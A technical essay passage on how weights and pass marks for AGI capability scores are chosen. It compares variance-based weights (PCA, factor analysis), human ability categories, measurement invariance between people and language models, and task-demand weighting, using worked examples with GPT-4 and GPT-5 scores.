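Electricity gets less weight in a Brazilian city than in the countryside because it does little in the city to separate richer households from poorer ones, though it is no less useful there. This is reasonable for an index of relative wealth, and Howe and colleagues stress that wealth indices can only measure a household's position relative to others in the same population. Measuring whether a household has everything it needs would require a different index.

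An AGI score is closer to the second kind, since 100% is supposed to mean that a system has all the abilities of a well-educated adult. Variance-based totals have no built-in equivalent. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer rescales the first principal component so that the weakest model in the sample scores 0 and the strongest scores 100. GPT-4 gets 58, GPT-4o gets 86, and o1-preview, a model from 2024, gets 100. These scores are high because the scale ends at the best model tested and the battery contains only knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. Uneven weighting can't explain them, since the five benchmarks have almost equal weights.

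Scores can also change a lot while the ranking barely changes. On *StoreBench*, the leading model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scores from 0.61 to 0.75 depending on the weights. *One Capability or Many?* cites a price index that its author built from benchmark scores. Removing benchmarks that models may have seen in training left the ranking of models almost unchanged (correlation 0.998) but changed the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6.

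### GPT-4 and GPT-5 with new weights

The published scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 on ten equally weighted abilities, given at the start, show how large the effect on an AGI score could be. The two models have the same scores for memory storage (0 and 0), memory retrieval (4 and 4) and speed (3 and 3). With only two models, all the variance lies along the line between their two sets of scores. PCA on unstandardised scores therefore weights each ability by the difference between the models:

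- reasoning: 7 points
- mathematics and hearing: 6 points each
- reading and writing, and vision: 4 points each
- working memory: 2 points
- general knowledge: 1 point
- memory storage, memory retrieval and speed: 0 points

The differences between GPT-5's and GPT-4's capability scores add up to 30. Reasoning accounts for 7 of those points, so it gets 7/30 = 23% of the weight. Multiplying GPT-5's scores by the differences and adding the results gives 218 out of a possible 300, or 73%. GPT-4 gets 60 out of 300, or 20%.

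Standardising first gives all seven remaining abilities the same variance, and so the same weight. Applied to the original scores, these weights give GPT-5 50 points out of 70 and GPT-4 20 out of 70. Strictly speaking, though, they apply to standardised scores, and converting them back gives general knowledge 40% of the total because the two models differ so little on it. GPT-4 then does much better:

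| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ten equal weights** | 27% | 57% |
| **PCA, unstandardised scores** | 20% | 73% |
| **PCA, standardised, weights applied to original scores** | 29% | 71% |
| **PCA, standardised, weights converted back** | 45% | 73% |

GPT-5 falls 27 to 29 points short of 100%, instead of 43. Most of the change comes from dropping three abilities, on which it earns only 23% of the available points in total, compared with 71% on the other seven.

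This example uses only two models, both now out of date, so it can't provide an estimate of what the weights should be. But memory storage would still get zero weight if a thousand models all scored 0 on it.

With any of the three sets of PCA weights, a system with no long-term memory could therefore score 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even a system scoring 90% on their scale would be functionally impaired by "amnesia" if it scored zero on memory storage. Khoja and Hiscott count long-term memory storage among the last obstacles to AGI, and these weights would remove that obstacle without any improvement in the models.

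### Adding models that have the missing ability

One reply is that the sample is too narrow. If it includes both models that can store memories and models that can't, storage varies and can get a weight. Vyas and Kumaranayake similarly recommend adding variables that capture differences between households in places where they own much the same things.

For an AI system, though, variance alone isn't enough. The weight also depends on whether models with good memory tend to be good at everything else. Suppose that nine abilities all correlate with each other at 0.75, and that memory storage correlates equally with each of them:

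| Correlation of storage with the others | Weight of storage, PCA | Weight of storage, one-factor analysis |
|---|---|---|
| **0.75** | 10% | 10% |
| **0.30** | 5% | 1% |
| **0.10** | 2% | 0.4% |
| **0** | 0% | 0% |
| **−0.10** | −2% | −0.4% |

If the first models with long-term memory came from small developers and were mediocre at other tasks, storage could get a negative weight, and a model would lose points for remembering things. If the leading developers instead added memory to their best models first, storage could count for a tenth of the total score.

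The weight might not last, either. It would fall again once every model had good long-term memory, as weights do for benchmarks that most models have mastered.

Test scores might also vary because of an ability other than the one being tested. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "capability contortions", in which a system uses one ability to make up for the lack of another. For example, developers often make up for a model's missing long-term memory by giving it a very long text to work from. If a memory test allowed this, scores would vary with how much text each model could handle, and the test could get a substantial weight even if none of the models could store anything long-term.

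Making this reply means accepting that the weights depend on which models developers have built so far. Until some model has an ability, no model with that ability can be added to the sample, so the definition can't be used to show that the ability is missing.

### Adding people or other kinds of systems

People already have the missing abilities, so another reply is to include them in the sample. Take GPT-4, GPT-5 and one adult with full marks on all ten abilities. PCA on the unstandardised scores then gives very different weights:

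| Ability | GPT-4 and GPT-5 only | With one adult added |
|---|---|---|
| **General knowledge** | 3% | 3% |
| **Reading and writing** | 13% | 5% |
| **Mathematics** | 20% | 7% |
| **On-the-spot reasoning** | 23% | 13% |
| **Working memory** | 7% | 11% |
| **Long-term memory storage** | 0% | 15% |
| **Long-term memory retrieval** | 0% | 9% |
| **Visual processing** | 13% | 14% |
| **Auditory processing** | 20% | 13% |
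| **Speed** | 0% | 10% |
| **GPT-4's total** | 20% | 17% |
| **GPT-5's total** | 73% | 49% |

Memory storage goes from no weight to the largest weight, and GPT-5's score falls from 73% to 49%. The new weights are large where models are furthest from the adult, which makes more sense for measuring the distance to AGI. But this is only because someone chose an adult as the reference point. The sample no longer shows how machines differ from each other, which was the original reason for taking the weights from machines.

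The number of people would also matter. In a sample with thousands of people and a few models, differences among people would largely determine the weights. Memory storage would then be undervalued for the same reason it is in Reynolds's weights from human data.

Other kinds of machines are a poor substitute for people in the sample. Suppose the third member is a database with full marks for memory storage and zero for everything else. The first component then contrasts the database with the language models, and storage gets a weight of −23%. Specialised systems add variance, but they tend to be good at one thing and bad at the rest, which makes a positive correlation between abilities less likely.

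### Setting a minimum for each ability

The last reply accepts that a weighted sum can hide a missing ability and changes how the scores combine. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, by Fares Fourati, uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

Mₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

Here the s values are a system's scores on n abilities. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, weak abilities pull the result down more, and in the limit only the weakest ability counts. Fourati also averages the results over all exponents from −1 to 1. The paper uses an earlier total of 58% for GPT-5:

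| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary average (p = 1)** | 27% | 58% |
| **p = 0.5** | 16% | 50% |
| **Geometric mean (p = 0)** | 0% | 16% |
| **Harmonic mean (p = −1)** | 0% | 0% |
| **Average over p from −1 to 1** | 7% | 24% |

A single zero score would make GPT-5's geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one-millionth of full marks, which gives 16%. Replacing them with 1% of full marks would give 39%. The 24% in the last row also depends on the replacement value, so neither 16% nor 24% is a reliable measure of the distance to AGI.

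A strict minimum avoids that problem, but both models score 0% under it, so it shows no progress between them. Fourati notes that the score changes only when the weakest ability improves. The result also depends on how finely the abilities are divided. When Fourati applies a geometric mean within each ability, GPT-5's hearing score drops from 60% to almost zero because the model fails the tests of rhythm and musical judgement, despite full marks for speech recognition.

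The method of combining scores may affect model rankings as little as the weights do. *PRISM-VLM* (2026), a benchmark for small models that process images and text, combines its scores with a harmonic mean. Replacing the harmonic mean with an ordinary average, a geometric mean or a strict minimum gave rankings of its 42 models that correlated with the original ranking at 0.94 or more.

A less strict version sets a pass mark for each ability and uses the weighted total only to rank systems that haven't passed them all. A system without memory could then top the ranking but couldn't count as AGI. Variance-based weights work reasonably well for ranking, but they can't define AGI by themselves, because people have to choose both the abilities and the pass marks. The choice of pass mark matters a good deal, since GPT-5 passes on three of the ten abilities if the mark is 8 points out of 10, and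 on eight if it is 4.

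## Human ability categories compared with weights taken from machines

Setting weights or pass marks for an AGI score first requires a list of abilities. The list can come from research on people, from the ways machines differ from one another, or from the tasks a system is supposed to do. The choice between people and machines depends partly on whether a test that measures an ability in people measures the same ability in a language model.

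### The case for human categories

If AGI means an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, a list of human abilities is the obvious place to start, because people are the only example of general intelligence that nearly everyone accepts. Hendrycks and colleagues consider CHC theory the best-validated model of human cognition, and a century of test data supports it. Factor analyses of language models began only in 2023, and their results still differ on whether there is one factor or eight.

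A list of human abilities also covers some that existing benchmarks neglect. In Google DeepMind's framework, Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the testing of metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), attention, learning and social cognition. A factor analysis can't find a factor that no test in the battery measures, so an analyst who looked only at existing scores wouldn't notice that these four were missing.

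Tasks that people find easy can expose other weaknesses in models. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 prompts that people can solve easily, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They grouped the prompts into families of four and tested 18 models. The best five got 96% to 98% of single attempts right and succeeded at least once in every family, but on average they succeeded every time in only 85.8% of families. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

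Part of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time gets four independent attempts all right only 89% of the time. The researchers also chose prompts on which a failure would be surprising, so the exam doesn't measure how common such failures are among easy tasks in general. Still, the gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across the 18 models. That is enough variation that even variance-based weighting could give reliability a substantial weight. But someone had to think of testing reliability first, and Kelly and colleagues thought of it by starting from what people find simple.

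### The case for machine categories

Human research doesn't dictate a single list. Hendrycks and colleagues and Burnell and colleagues both started from it, both ended up with ten categories, and chose quite different ones:

| Area | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory** | three abilities, 30% of the score | one faculty, with learning as another |
| **Mathematics** | one ability, 10% | no faculty of its own |
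| **Speed** | one ability, 10% | measured separately from the faculties |
| **Attention, metacognition, executive functions, social cognition** | no abilities of their own | four faculties |

Burnell and colleagues explain that "long-term" and "short-term" memory are mechanisms of the human brain and may have no counterpart in an AI system, so they ask only how well a system keeps track of information over time. Hendrycks and colleagues count three memory abilities separately. If they had combined the three into one of eight equally weighted abilities, GPT-5's total would have been 65% instead of 57%. Machine data could help with this choice by showing whether systems that do well on one kind of memory test also do well on the others.

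*Position* (2025), a paper calling for tests designed specifically for AI, gives a more general reason to distrust human categories. The makers of a human test estimate its loadings from a particular population, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89. A language model doesn't belong to that population, so the loadings may not apply to it. The ability itself may not apply to models either, because human abilities developed in creatures with bodies and social lives. A model's score on the test may therefore not measure what a person's score measures.

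Machines also have abilities that no list of human abilities would contain. People take in text through their eyes, ears or fingers, while language models receive it directly as a separate kind of input. Burnell and colleagues include this ability in their taxonomy. They note that some AI systems can also perceive with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light, and they expect more such abilities to appear.

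The other argument for machine categories is that two human categories can merge into one in machines. Ilić and Gignac, for example, found a single factor that combined specialist knowledge with reading and writing. A score that gives each of those two categories ten points then counts much the same thing twice.

This argument works better for tests than for abilities. Scores on two arithmetic tests with nearly identical questions will stay correlated whatever developers build next. But abilities may rise together only because the same companies invest in both, and that correlation will weaken once a company neglects one.

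### Generality as a pattern of correlations

In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) go further than taking weights from machines by identifying AGI itself with the positive manifold rather than with a level of ability. They want psychologists and AI researchers to share a vocabulary, and psychologists define general intelligence as what performances on many different tests have in common.

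A general factor then has an obvious role in setting weights. But the definition applies to a set of systems, and it can give odd results for any one of them. If a company built an AI that could do everything a well-educated adult can, and all its competitors replaced their systems with exact copies, the scores would no longer vary, so they wouldn't correlate, and the evidence of AGI would disappear. Yet a group of weak models shows a perfect positive manifold if the same model always does slightly better than the rest.

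Gignac and Szodorai could reply that human *g* has the same property. If everyone had identical abilities, no test could reveal a general factor, even though people would be no less intelligent. That is a fair defence of using the same term for the same statistical pattern, but it doesn't help determine whether a particular system has reached AGI, because a pattern of correlations contains no threshold.

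Gignac and Szodorai don't treat a positive manifold as sufficient for intelligence. They conclude that the evidence available in 2024 supported artificial achievement and expertise more than artificial intelligence. They treat generality and intelligence as separate requirements, and factor analysis bears mainly on generality.

### What measurement invariance requires

Whether human categories hold for machines is a question about measurement invariance, the condition that a test relates to the same underlying ability in the same way in two populations. In a factor model, the score of a person or system with ability η is

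score = τ + λη + error

Here λ is the loading, in raw score points, and τ is the intercept, the expected score when η is 0. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, lists the usual three levels. Each level includes the requirements of the one above it:

| Level | What must be the same for people and models | What this would justify |
|---|---|---|
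| **Configural** | which tests belong to which factor | describing models with human categories |
| **Metric** | the loadings | applying human loadings to models |
| **Scalar** | the intercepts | comparing a model's ability with a person's |

Suppose two tests measure reasoning, one with word puzzles and one with picture puzzles. The average person scores 50 on each, and each extra unit of reasoning ability adds 10 points. Models score the same as people of equal reasoning ability on word puzzles, but 20 points lower on picture puzzles because their vision is poor. The loadings are the same for people and models, but the intercept for picture puzzles differs, so the tests have metric invariance but not scalar invariance. A model that reasons as well as the average person scores 50 on word puzzles and 30 on picture puzzles. Its weighted average is 4 points below the person's if picture puzzles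 have 20% of the weight and 16 points below if they have 80%, although the gap is due entirely to vision.

If each unit of reasoning also added only 2 points to a model's score on picture puzzles, rather than the 10 it adds to a person's, metric invariance would fail too. A 10-point gap would then reflect a difference of one unit of reasoning between two people but five units between two models.

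Researchers often compare loadings with the congruence coefficient, which *Plausible but Not Valid* also uses. By convention, 0.85 to 0.94 is a fair match and 0.95 or more means that the factors are the same. The coefficient is lenient when all loadings are positive. Suppose that four tests load 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5 on a general factor in people, and 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8 in models. The coefficient is

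(4 × 0.8 × 0.5) / (2 × 0.8² + 2 × 0.5²) = 0.90

This coefficient counts as a fair match even though the order is reversed. With one-factor scoring, the first two tests each get 38% of the weight in people but 12% in models, so a fairly high coefficient wouldn't justify using human weights for models.

A definition of AGI can avoid some of these requirements. Burnell and colleagues focus on what a system accomplishes, whatever mechanism it uses. If "reasoning" only names performance on a certain set of tasks, researchers can give people and models the same tasks without assuming anything about an underlying ability. But Burnell and colleagues also want each task to isolate one faculty, and they warn that the results may not reflect general capability otherwise. Invariance matters again once researchers use a score to draw conclusions about tasks outside the test.

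Tools make it harder to measure a single ability. Burnell and colleagues would test whole systems, including their built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together. But if a system can search the internet during a history test, the test measures searching instead of memory. They suggest giving the human participants the same tools, which makes the conditions fairer, but the test still doesn't measure memory.

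### People and models on the same questions

*Plausible but Not Valid* finds a large difference between people and language models in how answers to work questionnaires group together. In the study, 37 models played the part of survey respondents. In the human data, 4 of 12 pairs of subscales were too closely related to count as separate, compared with an average of 67% of pairs in the models' data. These results concern how well models imitate attitudes, and may not carry over to differences in ability between models.

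García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, come closer by using 839 questions from Spain's January 2026 entrance exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. They tested GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and three Claude 4.5 models, each with two prompts, for 12 configurations in total. The best configuration answered 94.8% of the questions correctly.

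If the models were simply very good candidates, they would tend to do worst on the questions that people found hard. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón simulated this, assuming a single ability on which models have a uniform advantage. The rank correlation between human and machine success on each question was 0.63 in the simulation (range 0.59 to 0.66), compared with 0.40 in the real data.

That is decent evidence against scalar invariance, but it depends on the simulation's assumptions and on a small part of the exams. All 12 configurations answered 668 of the 828 questions in the comparison correctly, so only the other 160 provide evidence about what machines find difficult. As in the picture-puzzle example, the models did worse on questions with images. Their odds of answering correctly were about a third as high on these questions, even when they could see the images. After the researchers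 adjusted for how plausible the options were, the models also showed no particular tendency to choose the wrong answer that most human candidates chose.

The match is weaker still in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*. On its 22-question chemistry test, 931 students and six chatbots had similar average scores, 71% and 76%. But the published success rates for each question correlate at only −0.07 between the two groups, with a wide 95% confidence interval of about −0.5 to 0.4 because there are so few questions. The chatbots did much better than the students on a question about conservation of mass (98% correct versus 48%) and much worse on one that required interpreting a simplified diagram of particles (48% versus 92%).

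To find such questions, the researchers used a statistical model of the log-odds of a correct answer:

log-odds = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃RG

R is the score on the rest of the test, and G is 0 for a student and 1 for a chatbot. If a question works the same way for both groups, β₂ and β₃ are zero. A nonzero β₂ means that one group has the same advantage at every level of ability, much like a difference in intercepts. A nonzero β₃ means that success rises faster with ability in one group, much like a difference in loadings. The model flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry questions and 10 of the 40 on a university entrance exam.

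A simpler method flagged 17 and 29 questions. The researchers report that the two methods often disagreed, for example by pointing in opposite directions on the first chemistry question. The two published lists give opposite directions for all 20 questions the statistical model flagged. The simpler method's labels also contradict the raw success rates on all 17 of its chemistry questions. Someone probably reversed the signs in one list, in which case the methods agree better than the paper suggests.

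A more serious problem is that the chatbot data consist of 20 runs of each of six chatbots, which provide far less information than 120 independent test-takers would. The researchers checked for false alarms by replacing the chatbots with random groups of students, and the statistical model produced none on the entrance exam. But students answer independently of each other, unlike repeated runs of the same chatbot. A closer imitation of the chatbot data would copy each of six students' answers 20 times with small changes, and would probably produce more false alarms.

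Both exam studies cast doubt on whether equal total scores mean equal ability in people and models. Neither tests whether abilities such as reasoning, memory and perception form separate factors in machines. To find out, researchers would need several tests of each ability and a large sample of unrelated models. The models would have to differ in every ability, since nobody can estimate a loading from scores that are all zero.

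### The same blind spot in human data

When weights are based on variance, an ability that every machine lacks gets no weight. Factor analysis of human abilities has a similar problem, because nearly all adults can recognise a cup, follow a conversation and remember yesterday, so these abilities account for little of the variation between people.

Suppose that adults score 50 on average on a memory test, with a standard deviation of 10, and that one adult in 10,000 has amnesia so severe that they score 0. These people add 0.0001 × 50² = 0.25 to a variance of 100, so the difference between having a memory and having none accounts for about 0.25% of the variance. Nearly all the rest comes from differences among people with ordinary memories, so the test's loading doesn't measure how much it matters to have a memory at all.

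CHC theory includes memory because psychologists can make memory tests hard enough that people's scores differ. Everyone can remember their own name, but people vary in how much of a long word list they can recall. The theory could omit abilities that have no harder version, or whose harder versions psychologists never thought to test.

Human loadings therefore can't measure importance, as Reynolds's low weight for memory storage already suggested. Human categories are less affected, because factor analysis is only one way to find them. Burnell and colleagues also draw on experiments, brain imaging, computational models and studies of patients. If an injury destroys one ability and spares another, the two are separate, even though everyone without the injury has both. Learning a skill and learning facts, for example, can be separated in this way. Their taxonomy also includes edge detection,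 object recognition and the ability to notice unexpected changes, which a factor analysis of healthy adults might never reveal.

A factor analysis of either people or machines alone would miss an ability that all people have and all machines lack, because it doesn't vary within either group. Yet such an ability is clearly part of what separates machines from AGI. Other research on the mind can identify it, and testing people and machines on the same tasks can then show the gap. Human research therefore has a much larger advantage in deciding which abilities belong on the list than in deciding how much each should count.

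### Weighting by what tasks demand

Differences among people or machines don't show how much an ability matters for getting something done. Examining the tasks is a more direct way to find out. People, or language models following written instructions, can rate each task from 0 to 5 for how much reasoning, knowledge, memory and so on it demands. A system's level on one ability is the demand at which it succeeds half the time, on tasks that demand little of any other ability. Adding other models to the comparison doesn't change that level.

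The same ratings can produce weights. Suppose an office job consists of 100 tasks, of which 30 need only reasoning, 20 need only long-term memory and 50 need both. A system without reasoning fails 80 tasks, and one without memory fails 70. Dividing each figure by their sum, 150, gives reasoning 53% of the weight and memory 47%. Memory's weight stays at 47% even if every existing model scores zero on it, so this approach avoids the zero-variance problem.

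A weighted total can mislead. A system with perfect reasoning and no memory would score 53% but could do only 30 of the 100 tasks, because half of them need both abilities. The weights also depend on the tasks. If the tasks were unconnected exam questions, memory might get a weight of zero. That is reasonable if the purpose is stated, but a definition of AGI would need a representative sample of everything a well-educated adult can do, and no one has agreed on a list of what that includes.

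In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that no such list could settle how to measure general intelligence. They understand general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many environments. There are countless possible goals and environments, and they see no non-arbitrary way to sort and weight them. Someone could still classify tasks, weight the classes, measure performance and add a rule that lowers the score for serious weaknesses, but they argue that another method about as plausible would produce a very different number.

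Chilson and Schwitzgebel also object to using people as the standard. People learn languages easily and find abstract logic hard, and most of their plans would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, and nobody proposes them as the benchmark. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and subhuman at others, with occasional mistakes that few people would make. If they are right, neither failing an easy task nor getting a high IQ score settles whether a system has general intelligence.

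Some comparisons don't need weights, because a system that is better at everything scores higher under any positive weights. For two systems with ten unrelated abilities, one is better at everything in about 1 of 512 comparisons. If the abilities correlate at 0.75, roughly as recent benchmarks do, and the scores are normally distributed, this happens about 40% of the time. The arbitrariness that Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe is therefore a smaller problem for comparing current models than for saying how far any of them is from AGI.

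Their complaint about human standards is also weaker against a definition that openly adopts one. Matching a well-educated adult is a narrow goal among all the things a mind might do, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether AI can replace such an adult at work.

Burnell and colleagues assign no weights to their ten faculties, and they write that researchers still need to find out how much each one matters for practical tasks. They took the faculties from research on people, even though Ryan Burnell had earlier led the study that found three factors in language models.

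### Combining human categories with machine data

A combined scheme can take its categories from human research, set the weight of each by a stated judgement or an analysis of task demands, and use machine data to identify redundant tests within each category. Long-term memory then keeps its weight no matter how little models' scores on it vary, and a dozen similar mathematics tests can't dominate the total score.

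Suppose a category has five tests. Four are nearly the same and correlate at 0.95 with each other, and each correlates at 0.3 with the fifth. A simple correction for overlap adds up each test's correlations with all five tests, including itself, and makes its weight proportional to 1 divided by that sum. The sum is 4.15 for each of the four similar tests and 2.2 for the fifth:

| Method | Four similar tests together | Fifth test |
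|---|---|---|
| **Plain average** | 80% | 20% |
| **PCA** | 91% | 9% |
| **Correction for overlap** | 68% | 32% |

PCA gives a test more weight when it correlates with the others, while the correction gives it less, because it treats the correlation as a sign of repetition. The correction is therefore the better choice when the main reason for taking weights from machines is to avoid double counting.

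Several groups already use machine data to remove redundancy. Ai2 presents BenchMIRT partly as a way to build smaller and more focused evaluations. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks with results from 192 models. Three factors, named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained most of the differences between models. When each question was chosen based on the model's earlier answers, about ten questions were enough for several of the benchmarks, which cut the cost of testing by 97% to 99%.

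An AGI score would need some safeguards that a cheaper safety test might not. A test on which all models score zero doesn't help tell them apart, so a method that picks questions for that purpose could remove it, even though it may be the most important test in the set. Whoever runs the scheme would therefore have to protect such tests from removal. Tests that agree for current models may also stop agreeing for later ones, so their agreement would need to be checked again for each new generation.

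Overlap between categories is harder to deal with. If reasoning and mathematics correlate at 0.95 in machines, the combined scheme still gives both their full weight. A supporter of machine categories would call this double counting, and it does inflate a weighted total. But it does little harm if AGI requires a pass in every category, because a system that passes one of two nearly identical tests will usually pass the other.

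Pass marks taken from people can be stricter than they sound. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the human median on all ten faculties can match at least half of the people in the sample. That is true for each faculty separately. But if the faculties correlate at 0.5, about as strongly as human ability tests usually do, and scores are normally distributed, only one person in 11 is above the median on all ten. A system exactly at the median on every faculty would beat only about 9% of people on all ten, and only about one person in 100,000 would reach the 99th percentile on all ten. Most adults would fail even the median milestone, so a definition meant to match an ordinary adult needs lower pass marks or has to allow a few abilities to fall below the median.
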